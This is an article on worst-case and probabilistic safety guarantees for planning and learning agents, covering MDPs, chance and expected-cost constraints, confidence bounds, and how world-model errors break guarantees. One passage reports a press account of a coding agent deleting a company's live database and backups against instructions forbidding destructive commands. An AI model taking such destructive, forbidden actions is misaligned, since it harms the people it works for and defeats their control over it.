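# Worst-case guarantees and probabilistic safety claims for planning and learning agents

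## Agents whose actions can turn out in several ways

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a warehouse robot or a program that manages a company's servers, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Many of an agent's actions can have more than one outcome. A gripper may lift a box or drop it, and a file transfer may finish or break off halfway. When a possible outcome would do serious damage, the people responsible for the agent want some assurance in advance, which can take two forms. A worst-case guarantee covers every possible outcome of the agent's actions, however unlikely. A probabilistic safety claim allows for harm and gives its probability, such as one in a million per year. Precise versions of both come from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action ahead of time. Both are harder to give for an agent that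 has learned its behaviour from data.

### The basic terms

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, carries mail and tidies a laboratory. Its state consists of six facts: which of five places the robot is in, how tidy the laboratory is on a five-step scale, and the answers to four yes-or-no questions about mail and coffee. These facts allow 400 states, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number.

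An *action* is something the agent does to change the state, such as moving to the next room or handing over the mail. The state also changes without the agent acting, as when new mail arrives or someone leaves the laboratory in a mess. Planners usually include such events in the description of the action, so a single move can end with the robot in the next room and new mail in the box.

An *outcome set* is the list of results an action can have, with no probabilities attached. Someone who phones a friend may get the friend, the voicemail or an engaged tone. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of a harbour where the action "park" can put an item just unloaded from a ship in either of two parking areas, or leave it in transit if neither has room.

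A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. "Wait on red, cross on green" is a policy for a pedestrian. The agent observes the current state, looks up the action for it, carries the action out and observes again, until it reaches a state for which the policy has no entry. Here, a "plan" is a policy computed in advance, with an answer ready for each result that may come up. A fixed series of steps, which is what "plan" means in everyday speech, is enough only if the agent can predict the result of each step.

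The *goal* is the state or group of states that the agent is supposed to bring about, such as the coffee being on the user's desk. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define a *dead end* as a state from which even the best policy has probability zero of reaching the goal. Their example is a music lover who remembers only on the day that she has a ticket for a concert in another city. She can hire a business jet or take a much cheaper airline flight with a layover, and if she misses the connection, she is in a dead end.

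*Irreversible harm* is a harmful state that no later action can undo, such as the death of a climber on Mount Everest, another of their examples. It often coincides with a dead end, but not always. The music lover reaches a dead end but loses only the price of a ticket, a risk a sensible person might accept to save the price of a jet. Conversely, a robot that does irreversible harm by knocking an heirloom off a shelf can still reach its goal of delivering the coffee.

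If a dead end has a finite penalty, a planner can add that penalty to the other costs and choose the policy with the lowest average total. If the climber counts death as infinitely costly, every route with any risk of death has an infinite average cost, so the planner cannot use averages to rank those routes. Kolobov and colleagues therefore compare such policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, and by cost only when those probabilities are equal.

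### Two descriptions of an uncertain action

*Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998) gives three reasons why an agent cannot foresee the result of its actions: it may not know the full state of the world, it may not know everything an action does, and the environment may change by itself. A *world model* is the agent's or the designer's description of what each action can do. Planners write it in one of two ways.

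The simpler way, called nondeterministic planning, lists only the possible outcomes of each action. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If that set is empty, the agent cannot take the action there. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a robot waiter's action for picking up an item with two possible results, one in which the robot holds the item and one in which its battery is flat. The description does not indicate which is more common.

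The other way is to attach a probability to each result. A Markov decision process, or MDP, has the same states and actions, but for each state *s* and action *a* it gives a probability Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for every possible next state *s′*, and these probabilities add up to 1. When the office robot tries to move to the next room, it may get there 90% of the time and stay where it was the other 10%. The name comes from the Markov assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. An MDP normally also has costs or rewards, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the best total on average.

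Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020) explain in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that an MDP can be converted to outcome sets by keeping every result with probability above zero and deleting the probabilities. The original MDP can't be recovered from the outcome sets, because many MDPs reduce to the same ones. For example, an action that fails half the time and an action that fails once in a billion attempts both have the outcome set {success, failure}.

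That loss of information is the main objection to outcome sets, since a planner who has only the list must treat a rare accident the same as a common result. The argument for outcome sets is that the probabilities may be missing or wrong. Aminof and colleagues mention cases in which probabilities are unavailable, change over time or are hard to estimate, as when a robot meets an unexpected obstacle. Nau adds that a designer may want a policy that works for all possible outcomes, which makes even accurate probabilities unnecessary. Neither description includes a result that the designer never thought of.

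A list of an action's possible results also doesn't specify how one of them comes about. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) distinguishes an adversary, against whom the agent must succeed whatever happens, from nature, which sometimes produces unhelpful results but does not prevent success forever. Someone who keeps trying a stiff lock is assuming the second. Much of the difference between guarantees depends on which of the two the planner assumes.

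The two descriptions come from different fields. Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957, Howard developed them in 1960, and they belonged mainly to operations research until AI planners took them up in the 1990s, as Boutilier and colleagues recount. Alongside this work, a group of planning researchers borrowed from model checking, which verifies a system by searching the states that a finite model of it can reach. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, used it to compute plans that succeed under every listed outcome, with trial-and-error plans as a fallback. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999) formally defined trial-and-error plans. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, combined all three kinds of planning in one planner and proved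 its algorithms correct.

### Agents that learn their policy

In both traditions, the classic procedure starts with a person writing a model of what each action can do. An algorithm then computes a policy from the model, and anyone who doubts the policy can check the model action by action. A *learned agent* gets its policy from training, and there may be no such model to check.

The older approach is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards for good results and adjusts its policy accordingly. In *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Jensen and Veloso (2011) compare it with planning from outcome sets. If the Markov decision process is known beforehand, reinforcement learning is itself a kind of planning. If it is not, the agent learns about the world by acting, so the designer need not write a complete model.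 In theory, however, the agent is guaranteed to reach the best policy only after infinitely many trials, which no real training run can provide.

How thoroughly a person can check the resulting policy depends on its form. Jensen and Veloso mention two forms, a table and a function such as a neural network. A table has one row per state, so an auditor with enough patience can read all of it. A neural network's policy is spread over many numerical weights, so an auditor generally has to put the agent in a given situation and watch to find out what it does there.

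Today's most visible learned agents run on language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can also issue commands to a computer. The written instructions people use to steer these agents are only one input to the policy. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of reported AI failures, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent working on a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, along with the backups stored on the same volume. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that the agent's instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. These are press accounts, and the register's entry includes the word "reportedly". If they are accurate, someone who relied on the instructions would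 have been wrong about the policy.

Railway, the company's cloud provider, first told it that neither the database nor the backups could be recovered. Tom's Hardware later reported, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had widened a rule that delays deletions by 48 hours. Under such a rule, a person can undo the same command from the same agent for two days. Whether a harm is irreversible therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent, so a world model has to include the backups, the delays and the people who can step in.

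Mistakes of this sort matter more as agents act for longer without a person watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the company's Claude coding agent was working on its own for longer than before.

### A database to move

In this example, which is small enough to work out by hand, an agent must move a customer database to a new server and has three methods. It can convert the only copy of the data in place, overwriting it as it goes, so that a fault midway destroys the data. It can copy the data to the new server, verify the copy and only then retire the original. Or it can hand the job to an engineer. The figures are invented for illustration.

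| Method | Time per attempt | Outcome set | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite in place | 1 hour | moved; lost for good | 99.9%; 0.1% |
| Copy and verify | 3 hours | moved; back at the start, unharmed | 90%; 10% |
| Engineer moves it by hand | 20 hours | moved | 100% |

The database can be in one of three states: start, moved or lost. The goal is "moved". "Lost" is a dead end and also an irreversible harm, because there is no older backup and the provider does not delay deletion. The agent can always see which state it is in, and a second copying attempt has the same chances as the first. The assumption about repeated attempts simplifies the example, but it is often false in practice. If the copy failed because the new disk is too small, it will fail again.

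The outcome sets alone show that overwriting is the only method that can destroy the data, but not that copying fails a hundred times as often. Someone who compares only the success rates, 99.9% for overwriting and 90% for copying, would choose overwriting despite that risk. The probabilities mislead here only if we treat all failures as equal, ignoring that a failed copy takes up three hours while a failed overwrite destroys all the customer's data.

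A policy for this agent can be as short as "at the start, copy". If the copy fails, the database is back at the start and the agent copies again, until a copy succeeds. Suppose the operator would rather have it call the engineer after two failed copies. No policy over the three states can express that, because the state after two failures is the same as the state before the first attempt. Nau describes the same difficulty with a robot that should try a door twice and then go to another one. The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the state includes the number of failed copies, the policy can have a separate entry for "at the start, two failures".

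Boutilier and colleagues name several standards by which someone might judge their office robot: whether its actions guarantee the goal, whether they maximise some measure of value, and whether they reach the goal often enough while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty. The best way to move the database depends on the standard. Overwriting is by far the quickest method. Using the engineer is the only method that always succeeds at the first attempt, but it takes twenty hours. Copying cannot do any damage, but nobody can say beforehand how many attempts it will need. Before the agent starts, its operator has to decide what to promise the customer, which model of the three methods to base that promise on, and how many hours to spend keeping it.

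## Writing the safety requirement precisely

A precise safety requirement specifies which runs of the agent count as successes and how certain it is that the agent will produce one. For example, an operator who tells a customer only that the database will be safe has not specified which runs would break that promise.

A *path* is one complete run of the agent, written as a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Each state after the first is a possible result of the action the policy chose in the previous state. *G* is the set of goal states and *B* is the set of harmful states. For a given policy and Markov decision process, Pr(…) is the probability that the path has some property, and E[…] is the average of some quantity over all paths.

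### Five promises

| Promise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | The agent reaches the goal, whatever results its actions have. | every path has some *s*ₖ in *G* |
| Probability one | The agent reaches the goal with probability 1. | Pr(some *s*ₖ is in *G*) = 1 |
| Chance constraint | The probability of failure over a stated period is at most δ. | Pr(failure by step *h*) ≤ δ |
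| Expected-cost constraint | The average total harm over a stated period is at most *d*. | E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₕ] ≤ *d* |
| Confidence bound | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most δ. | *U* ≤ δ, where Pr(*p* ≤ *U*) ≥ 0.95 for every possible *p* |

In the expected-cost constraint, *c*ₖ is the harm done at step *k*, such as the number of customer records lost. In the confidence bound, *p* is the agent's unknown true failure rate, and *U* is an upper limit that a tester calculates from test runs. The 95% describes the tester's method. If many testers each ran their own tests, at least 95% of them would get a *U* at or above the true rate.

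Verification researchers call a promise that holds for every outcome "sure" and one that holds with probability one "almost sure", as in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint.

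The next table applies the promises to four policies for the database, using the earlier invented figures. One of the policies needs the state that counts failed copies.

| Policy | Every outcome ends in "moved" | "Moved" with probability 1 | Chance of loss at most 1% per job | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | no | no | yes (0.1%) | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Copy until it works | no | yes | yes (0) | 3.3 hours | no limit |
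| Copy up to twice, then engineer | yes | yes | yes (0) | 3.5 hours | 26 hours |
| Engineer | yes | yes | yes (0) | 20 hours | 20 hours |

An expected-cost constraint of 0.01 lost databases per job allows the same policies as the 1% chance constraint, since one job can lose at most one database. Calling the engineer after two failures, instead of retrying the copy indefinitely, adds only about ten minutes to the average time and gives the customer a latest finishing time.

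The all-outcomes promise implies the probability-one promise, because if every path reaches the goal, the probability of reaching it is one. The reverse does not hold, because copying until it works succeeds with probability one even though there is a path on which every copy fails. Either promise implies a chance constraint with any δ if "failure" means never reaching the goal. If it means missing a deadline, the probability-one promise is not enough. For example, if the deadline is nine hours, there is a 0.1% chance that three copies fail in a row, so copying until it works violates a requirement that allows only a 0.01% chance of being late.

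Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that relates chance constraints to expected-cost constraints. The probability that a path contains any harmful step is at most the average number of harmful steps per path, because each path with harm counts once toward the probability and at least once toward the average. An average of at most 0.01 harmful steps therefore guarantees a probability of harm of at most 1%.

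The converse needs a further condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the two quantities are equal when the harmful event can happen at most once on a path. Otherwise the average can be much larger. Suppose a robot has a 0.5% chance of entering a forbidden zone, where it spends ten steps. The average is 0.05 forbidden steps, so a designer who enforces a 1% chance constraint by limiting the average to 0.01 will reject a robot that meets the constraint. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) notes that policies from this kind of substitution respect the safety limit but can be arbitrarily worse at the task than the best permitted policy.

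The confidence bound neither implies a chance constraint nor follows from one, because it also depends on chance in the test. Suppose a tester may claim a loss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, after 300 jobs without a lost database. An agent that always overwrites has a true loss rate below 1% but would fail this test about 26% of the time. An agent with a true loss rate of 1.2% would pass about 3% of the time, and the claim would then be false.

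### Reaching a goal and avoiding a harm

Any of these promises can be about a goal the agent should reach or a harm it should avoid. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) defines these as opposite objectives: a path meets a *reachability* objective if at least one of its states belongs to a target set, and a *safety* objective if all of its states belong to a safe set. The database agent that copies until it succeeds meets its safety objective under every outcome, because no failed copy damages the data, but it meets its reachability objective only with probability 1.

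Requiring an agent to avoid a harm "under every outcome" is the same as requiring it to avoid the harm "with probability 1", provided that the model has finitely many states and actions and every listed outcome has a probability above zero.

If no path enters *B*, the probability of entering *B* is zero, which settles one direction. For the other, suppose that some path does enter *B*, and that it does so for the first time at step *k*. Let *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on be the actions along the way. The probability that the agent's run begins with exactly these *k* steps is the product

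Pr(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × Pr(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × … × Pr(*s*ₖ | *s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ₋₁).

Every factor is positive because every step was possible, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. All runs that begin this way contain the harm, so the probability of harm is at least this product. A policy with zero probability of harm therefore has no path to harm. If the policy picks its actions at random, the product has an extra positive factor for each choice, and the same argument holds. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) gives the general formula.

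Even a roundabout path to harm counts. If an agent overwrites twenty databases in turn, each with an independent 0.001 chance of loss, the probability that it loses only the last one is 0.999¹⁹ × 0.001, a little under one in a thousand.

The proof fails for reaching a goal because a run that never arrives goes on forever, and a product of infinitely many positive factors can be zero. The chance that the database is still at the start is 10% after one attempt to copy it, 1% after two and 0.1% after three, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. An endless series of failures is possible but has probability 0. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies note that finding a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 is equivalent to strong-cyclic planning, the search for trial-and-error plans.

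De Alfaro and colleagues prove the result about avoidance in a harder setting, in which the agent faces an opponent who moves at the same moment. They also consider a weaker guarantee, "limit sure", which means that for every ε above zero the agent has a policy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Even this guarantee is equivalent to the all-outcomes one for avoidance, but not for reaching a goal. In one of their games, a player hiding behind a small hill wants to run home, and his opponent has a single snowball. If he runs with a small probability ε in each round, she has little chance of hitting him, and he gets home dry with probability 1 − ε. He can make ε as small as he likes but not zero, since a player who never runs may never get home.

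This last distinction disappears when the agent faces only chance, as in an MDP. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) records the known result that an agent able to get arbitrarily close to certainty of reaching its goal can also reach it with probability 1. For avoidance, this means that if no policy makes the harm impossible, there is a positive level of risk below which no policy can go. If overwriting were the only method and the customer insisted on the move, that level would be 0.1%, however carefully the operator designed the rest.

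Checking a promise of zero harm requires only a list of the possible outcomes, not their exact probabilities. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) uses this fact for an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. Until the agent learns more, it can take only the actions that are safe in all of them.

### Noise without an upper limit

The proof relied on a finite list of outcomes, but positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously. Engineers often model disturbances to them with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which gives even a huge disturbance some small probability. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies how to keep a position within fixed boundaries under such noise. Even with an exact model of how the system responds, every control leaves a positive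 probability that the next position is out of bounds, so no controller can guarantee staying in bounds for all outcomes, or even with probability one.

The fallback is a chance constraint on the whole trajectory, which requires the probability that the position ever leaves the boundaries to be at most δ. One way to meet it over *T* steps is to allow each step a risk of δ/*T*, since the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the risks. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) also accepts a bounded risk for small personal aircraft, because a strong enough gust can push the vehicle out of any safe region. It argues that passengers therefore have to accept some risk and should be able to set its limit.

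Some controllers are nevertheless claimed to be safe with probability 1 under Gaussian noise. Many of them use a *control barrier function*, a number that shrinks as the system nears the edge of its safe region and that the controller must keep above zero. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) refutes the claim for one class of these functions. The claim holds for another class, but only because the push away from the edge grows without limit, and fast enough, as the system approaches the edge. If the push grows without limit but too slowly, the system can still escape with some probability. A real motor can't supply an unlimited push because it has a maximum force.

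The impossibility arguably comes from the bell curve, which allows arbitrarily strong gusts, since no real gust is infinitely strong. A designer can instead set a maximum gust and require safety under every gust up to it. This gives a true all-outcomes guarantee, but the risk now depends on the chance that a gust exceeds the maximum.

### Errors in the wording

Safety requirements often omit the period they cover. Suppose a supplier promises that its agent loses a database with probability at most 0.1%, and the operator runs 1,000 jobs a year. If the risk is 0.1% per job and the jobs are independent, the chance of losing at least one database in the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, a risk of *p* per job becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* jobs. At 0.1% per job, this is 1% for ten jobs and 9.5% for a hundred, and it approaches certainty as the number of jobs grows. The same arithmetic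 applies to the steps within a job. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), a guarantee of 1 − ε for one step becomes (1 − ε)ᴷ for *K* steps. An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any loss in 1,000 jobs needs a limit of about 0.001% per job, a hundredth of the supplier's.

The 63% figure assumes that the jobs fail independently. If all 1,000 jobs run the same script, and the script has a 0.1% chance of containing a fault that destroys every database, then the chance of any loss in the year is 0.1%, but a loss would take all 1,000 databases. The average is one lost database per year in both cases, so it does not distinguish a probable loss of one or two databases from a small chance of losing all of them.

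An average is therefore a poor substitute when the operator means a probability. Averages are popular in reinforcement learning partly because they are convenient. Wachi and colleagues explain that the total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so an algorithm can add the two with a weight. Many methods also discount later harm, which moves the number further from a probability. Ono and colleagues object that such methods limit only the expected value of the cost and can't guarantee a strict upper limit on the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the probability of a collision during an episode as a separate kind of requirement. They note that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the average can imply the limit on the probability, but the two are not equivalent.

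*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how limiting total damage differs from limiting average damage. An agent may repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. If total damage must never exceed five, the best policy repeats the action exactly five times. If average damage must not exceed five, the best policy in the example continues with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average five units of damage, so the average alone would make them look equally safe. But the 5/6 probability implies that the second policy does more than five units of damage in about a third of episodes and at least twenty in about one in forty.

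Another error is to read a confidence level as a safety level. In the claim "95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%", the 1% limits how often the agent fails, and the 95% is the confidence in that limit, not the share of the time that the agent is safe. Raising the confidence to 99% does not make the agent safer; it only raises the number of failure-free test runs required from about 300 to about 460. Careful authors use separate symbols for the two levels. *Data-driven Safe Control of Linear Systems Under Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties* (2022), for example, uses ε for the risk level of the system's behaviour and 1 − β for the confidence level of the noise estimate that ε relies on.

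A confidence level should also specify the period it covers. Mestres and colleagues update their robot's policy *K* times during training. They prove that, if the first policy is safe, all the successive policies stay within a stated margin of the safety limit with probability at least 1 − *K*δ̄, where δ̄ is a small number that the designer chooses. With δ̄ at 0.01%, the guaranteed probability is 99% for a hundred updates but only 90% for a thousand.

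The last error is to promise that the agent will reach its goal but leave out harm along the way. "The agent will move the database, whatever happens" is still true if the agent sends the data over a connection that outsiders can read. It is just as easy to leave out the goal, and then an agent can meet a requirement to lose no data by never starting the job. Ono and colleagues avoid both errors in their example of a flight from Provincetown to Bedford with a detour through a scenic region. The passengers require that the probability of missing the scenic region or Bedford stay below 1%, that the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone be at most 0.0001%, and that the whole flight take at most 60 units of time. The second limit is 10,000 times stricter than the first because flying into a storm may kill the passengers, while missing the view would only annoy them.

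Both kinds of promise may conflict when they appear in one requirement. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann met this problem in a hardware specification, which required that every request eventually receive a grant and that no grant directly follow a cancel signal. No system can satisfy both, because the outside world can send cancel signals forever. Assuming that no cancel signal ever comes removes the conflict, but a system built on that assumption could ignore the signal, which defeats the signal's purpose. Any promise that depends on an assumption needs a check of how the agent behaves when the assumption fails.

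A requirement for the database that avoids these errors could have three conditions. Each job ends with the database on the new server within 26 hours, whatever the outcomes. Over the next 1,000 jobs, the probability that any customer loses data is at most 0.01%. No outsider can read the data at any point. In the invented model, an agent that copies up to twice and then calls the engineer meets the conditions on time and data loss. We can't check the condition on outsiders in that model because its states don't include who can read the data.

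## Describing what the agent's actions can do

A guarantee computed from a world model holds in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. A model can leave out a state that matters. The database model, for example, has no state in which outsiders read the data. A model can also include every relevant state but give the wrong probabilities of reaching them. These two kinds of error affect different guarantees in different ways.

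### What each promise needs from the model

An outcome set must be complete, meaning that it contains everything the action can do. In *FONDANT* (2026), a paper on planning with outcome sets, an action consists of a precondition (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and a finite set of effects, each of which adds some facts and deletes others. Copying the database might have the precondition "the new server has enough free space" and two effects, one that adds "moved" and one that changes nothing. If copying can actually have a third effect, the format provides no way to detect the omission.

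A probability model needs the same complete list of outcomes, because leaving one out gives it probability zero. Its probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the events happen. If the model gives each of 100,000 jobs a 0.1% chance of losing data, about 100 of them should lose data.

| Promise | What it needs | Typical error that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | every outcome that can happen | an outcome missing from the list |
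| Probability one | every outcome that can happen, and no success that cannot | a retry that can never succeed |
| Chance constraint | a complete list, calibrated probabilities, and the right links between attempts | a risk set too low |
| Expected-cost constraint | everything a chance constraint needs, and the size of each harm | a harm set too small |
| Confidence bound | no world model, but test runs that resemble the real jobs | tests easier than the real work |

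Listing an outcome that can't happen may rule out good plans, but it never makes an all-outcomes promise false. It can, however, make a probability-one promise false. As Aminof and colleagues point out, the probability-one promise depends only on the outcome sets and not on the exact probabilities, but the sets must include every possible outcome and no impossible ones. For example, the outcome set for copying should not include "moved" when the new disk is too small.

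No list of outcomes is complete, since the data centre could burn down during any of the three methods. But if the designer adds "anything may happen" to every action, no policy can keep a promise that covers every outcome. In practice the designer decides which events to leave out, and the guarantee doesn't cover those events. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly notes that a planner may be unsafe even if it finds no violations in its model, since the model may omit the relevant event.

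### A missing outcome and a wrong number

Suppose a bug makes the database agent's verification step accept a damaged copy once in 10,000 attempts, after which the agent retires the original. The true outcomes of copying are "moved" (90%), "back at the start" (9.99%) and "lost for good" (0.01%), but the operator's model includes only the first two.

The policy that copies up to twice and then calls the engineer no longer moves the database under every outcome, or even with probability one. Copying until it works no longer succeeds with probability one either. If the agent copies until it succeeds or loses the data, the probability of loss is only 0.0001 ÷ (1 − 0.0999), or about 0.011% per job, well below a limit of 1% per job. Over 1,000 jobs, however, the chance of at least one loss is about 10.5%, roughly a thousand times a limit of 0.01% for the whole period.

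An outcome omitted from the model makes a worst-case guarantee false, however rare it is, while it adds only about its own probability to the chance of failure on each attempt. This favors chance constraints, but only for someone who has some idea how likely the omitted outcomes are.

Wrong probabilities have the opposite pattern. Suppose that overwriting destroys the data 0.2% of the time rather than the modelled 0.1%. The all-outcomes verdict on overwriting is still "no". But if the customer accepts a risk of at most 0.15% per job, a policy that overwrites meets the limit in the model and breaks it in reality. The operator is unlikely to notice. The chance of getting through 100 jobs without a loss is 90% at the modelled risk and 82% at the true one. Even after 1,000 jobs, when the model predicts one loss on average, there is a 41% chance at the true risk that the operator has seen one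 loss or none.

### Writing the model by hand, from logs or from a simulator

A person who writes a model by hand can include events that nobody has observed. For example, an engineer can know that overwriting the only copy of a database could destroy it without having seen that happen. But the model will omit events the writer doesn't know are possible, and the writer's estimate of a small probability may be little more than a guess.

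Transition probabilities can be estimated by counting outcomes in logs instead of guessing. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses the simplest version of this as a baseline. The baseline estimates the probability of moving from state *s* to *s′* under action *a* as the number of times this happened divided by the number of times the agent took *a* in *s*. If the agent took *a* in *s* but never moved to *s′*, the estimate is zero. If the agent never took *a* in *s*, the baseline returns a default value without any warning, so a planner can't tell that value from a measurement.

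How likely is a log to miss something? If an outcome has probability *q* and the trials are independent, each trial misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* trials all miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a loss has a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in each independent trial, the probability of not seeing it is 97% after 300 trials and 37% after 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operator needs (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *q* is the probability of the loss per trial and *n* is the number of trials. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *q*), or 29,956 trials for this loss. The usual approximation is *n* ≈ 3/*q*.

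That number applies to one outcome. To be confident of having seen all of them, the operator needs outside information, because no finite number of trials can rule out a still rarer outcome. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, give guarantees for an MDP that an algorithm knows only by sampling, and the only number they require in advance is a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) notes that this bound also limits the number of possible outcomes. If every outcome has probability at least 1 in 10,000, there can be at most 10,000 of them. Adding up the chances of missing each one shows that about 122,000 trials are enough to see them all with 95% probability. If the operator also knows that there are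 at most three outcomes, about 41,000 are enough.

Calibration takes far more trials than detection. After *n* trials, the typical error of an estimated probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 times that far on either side. To keep the interval within a tenth of *p* on either side, *n* must be about 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (0.01 × *p*). At *p* = 0.001 this is about 384,000 trials, whereas 2,995 give a 95% chance of seeing such an event at least once. If each attempt takes an hour, measuring the risk of overwriting a database to this precision would take 44 years of machine time and destroy nearly 400 test databases.

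Real logs are worse than independent trials because people avoid the outcomes that matter most. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they turn into crashes, so almost all recorded encounters ended safely. Recording more of the same driving does not fill this gap, so the researchers staged pedestrian crossings under controlled conditions to collect some of the missing cases.

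Some methods learn from successful runs and still guarantee their plans. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) uses logged runs to limit what an action's preconditions and effects could be, and allows only plans that work under every remaining possibility. The method may miss a plan that exists, but any plan it finds will reach the goal. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the approach and shows that the number of logged runs it needs grows only in proportion to the potential size of the model. Both papers assume that an action always has the same result under the same conditions, and leave random outcomes to future work. For the database, these methods could learn that copying needs free disk space, but not that it sometimes fails for no visible reason.

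Trials are easy to run in a simulator, and no real database is lost when one fails. A simulator also allows *importance sampling*, which draws failures more often than they would naturally occur and gives each a correspondingly smaller weight. If one simulated run in a thousand ends in a loss, an analyst can make every losing run a hundred times as likely and count each loss as a hundredth. The analyst then needs about 3,500 runs instead of 384,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered sampling rarely reaches some of the important failures. A simulator produces only the failures that its programmers built in, so if nobody programmed the verification bug, the simulated runs will never include it.

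### Between a list and exact probabilities

Someone with limited data usually knows more than which outcomes are possible but less than their exact probabilities. If 10 of 100 attempts at copying fail harmlessly, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such failures is about 5% to 18%. An *interval MDP* records such a range for each transition. In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen also describe *parametric* MDPs, whose probabilities are formulas containing unknown quantities. An algorithm then divides the possible values of the unknowns into those that meet the requirement and those that violate it. Researchers have done this for models with about 100,000 states and two to four unknowns.

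Suppose that copying fails harmlessly between 5% and 18% of the time, and that its supplier guarantees only that it loses data in at most 0.02% of attempts. The worst case combines the highest value of each, which gives a loss probability of 0.0002 ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 0.024% per job. A limit of 0.05% holds for every model in the range. A limit of 0.02% may or may not hold, and only more data can show which. The range for loss starts at zero, so copying may never lose data, but the operator can't be sure of this and so can't make the all-outcomes promise.

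A *robust MDP* is the general form. For each state *s* and action *a*, it has a set 𝒰(*s*, *a*) of probability distributions that the designer considers possible, and the planner prepares for the least favourable one. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the standard treatments in 2005, for total costs over a fixed number of steps and for discounted costs. Applied to the chance *x*(*s*) of ever reaching harm from state *s*, the calculation is

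*x*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ max over *p* in 𝒰(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*) · *x*(*s′*) ],

with *x* = 1 in harmful states and *x* = 0 in the goal, where the run ends. For each action the planner finds the distribution that makes harm most likely, and then it picks the action for which that worst case is smallest.

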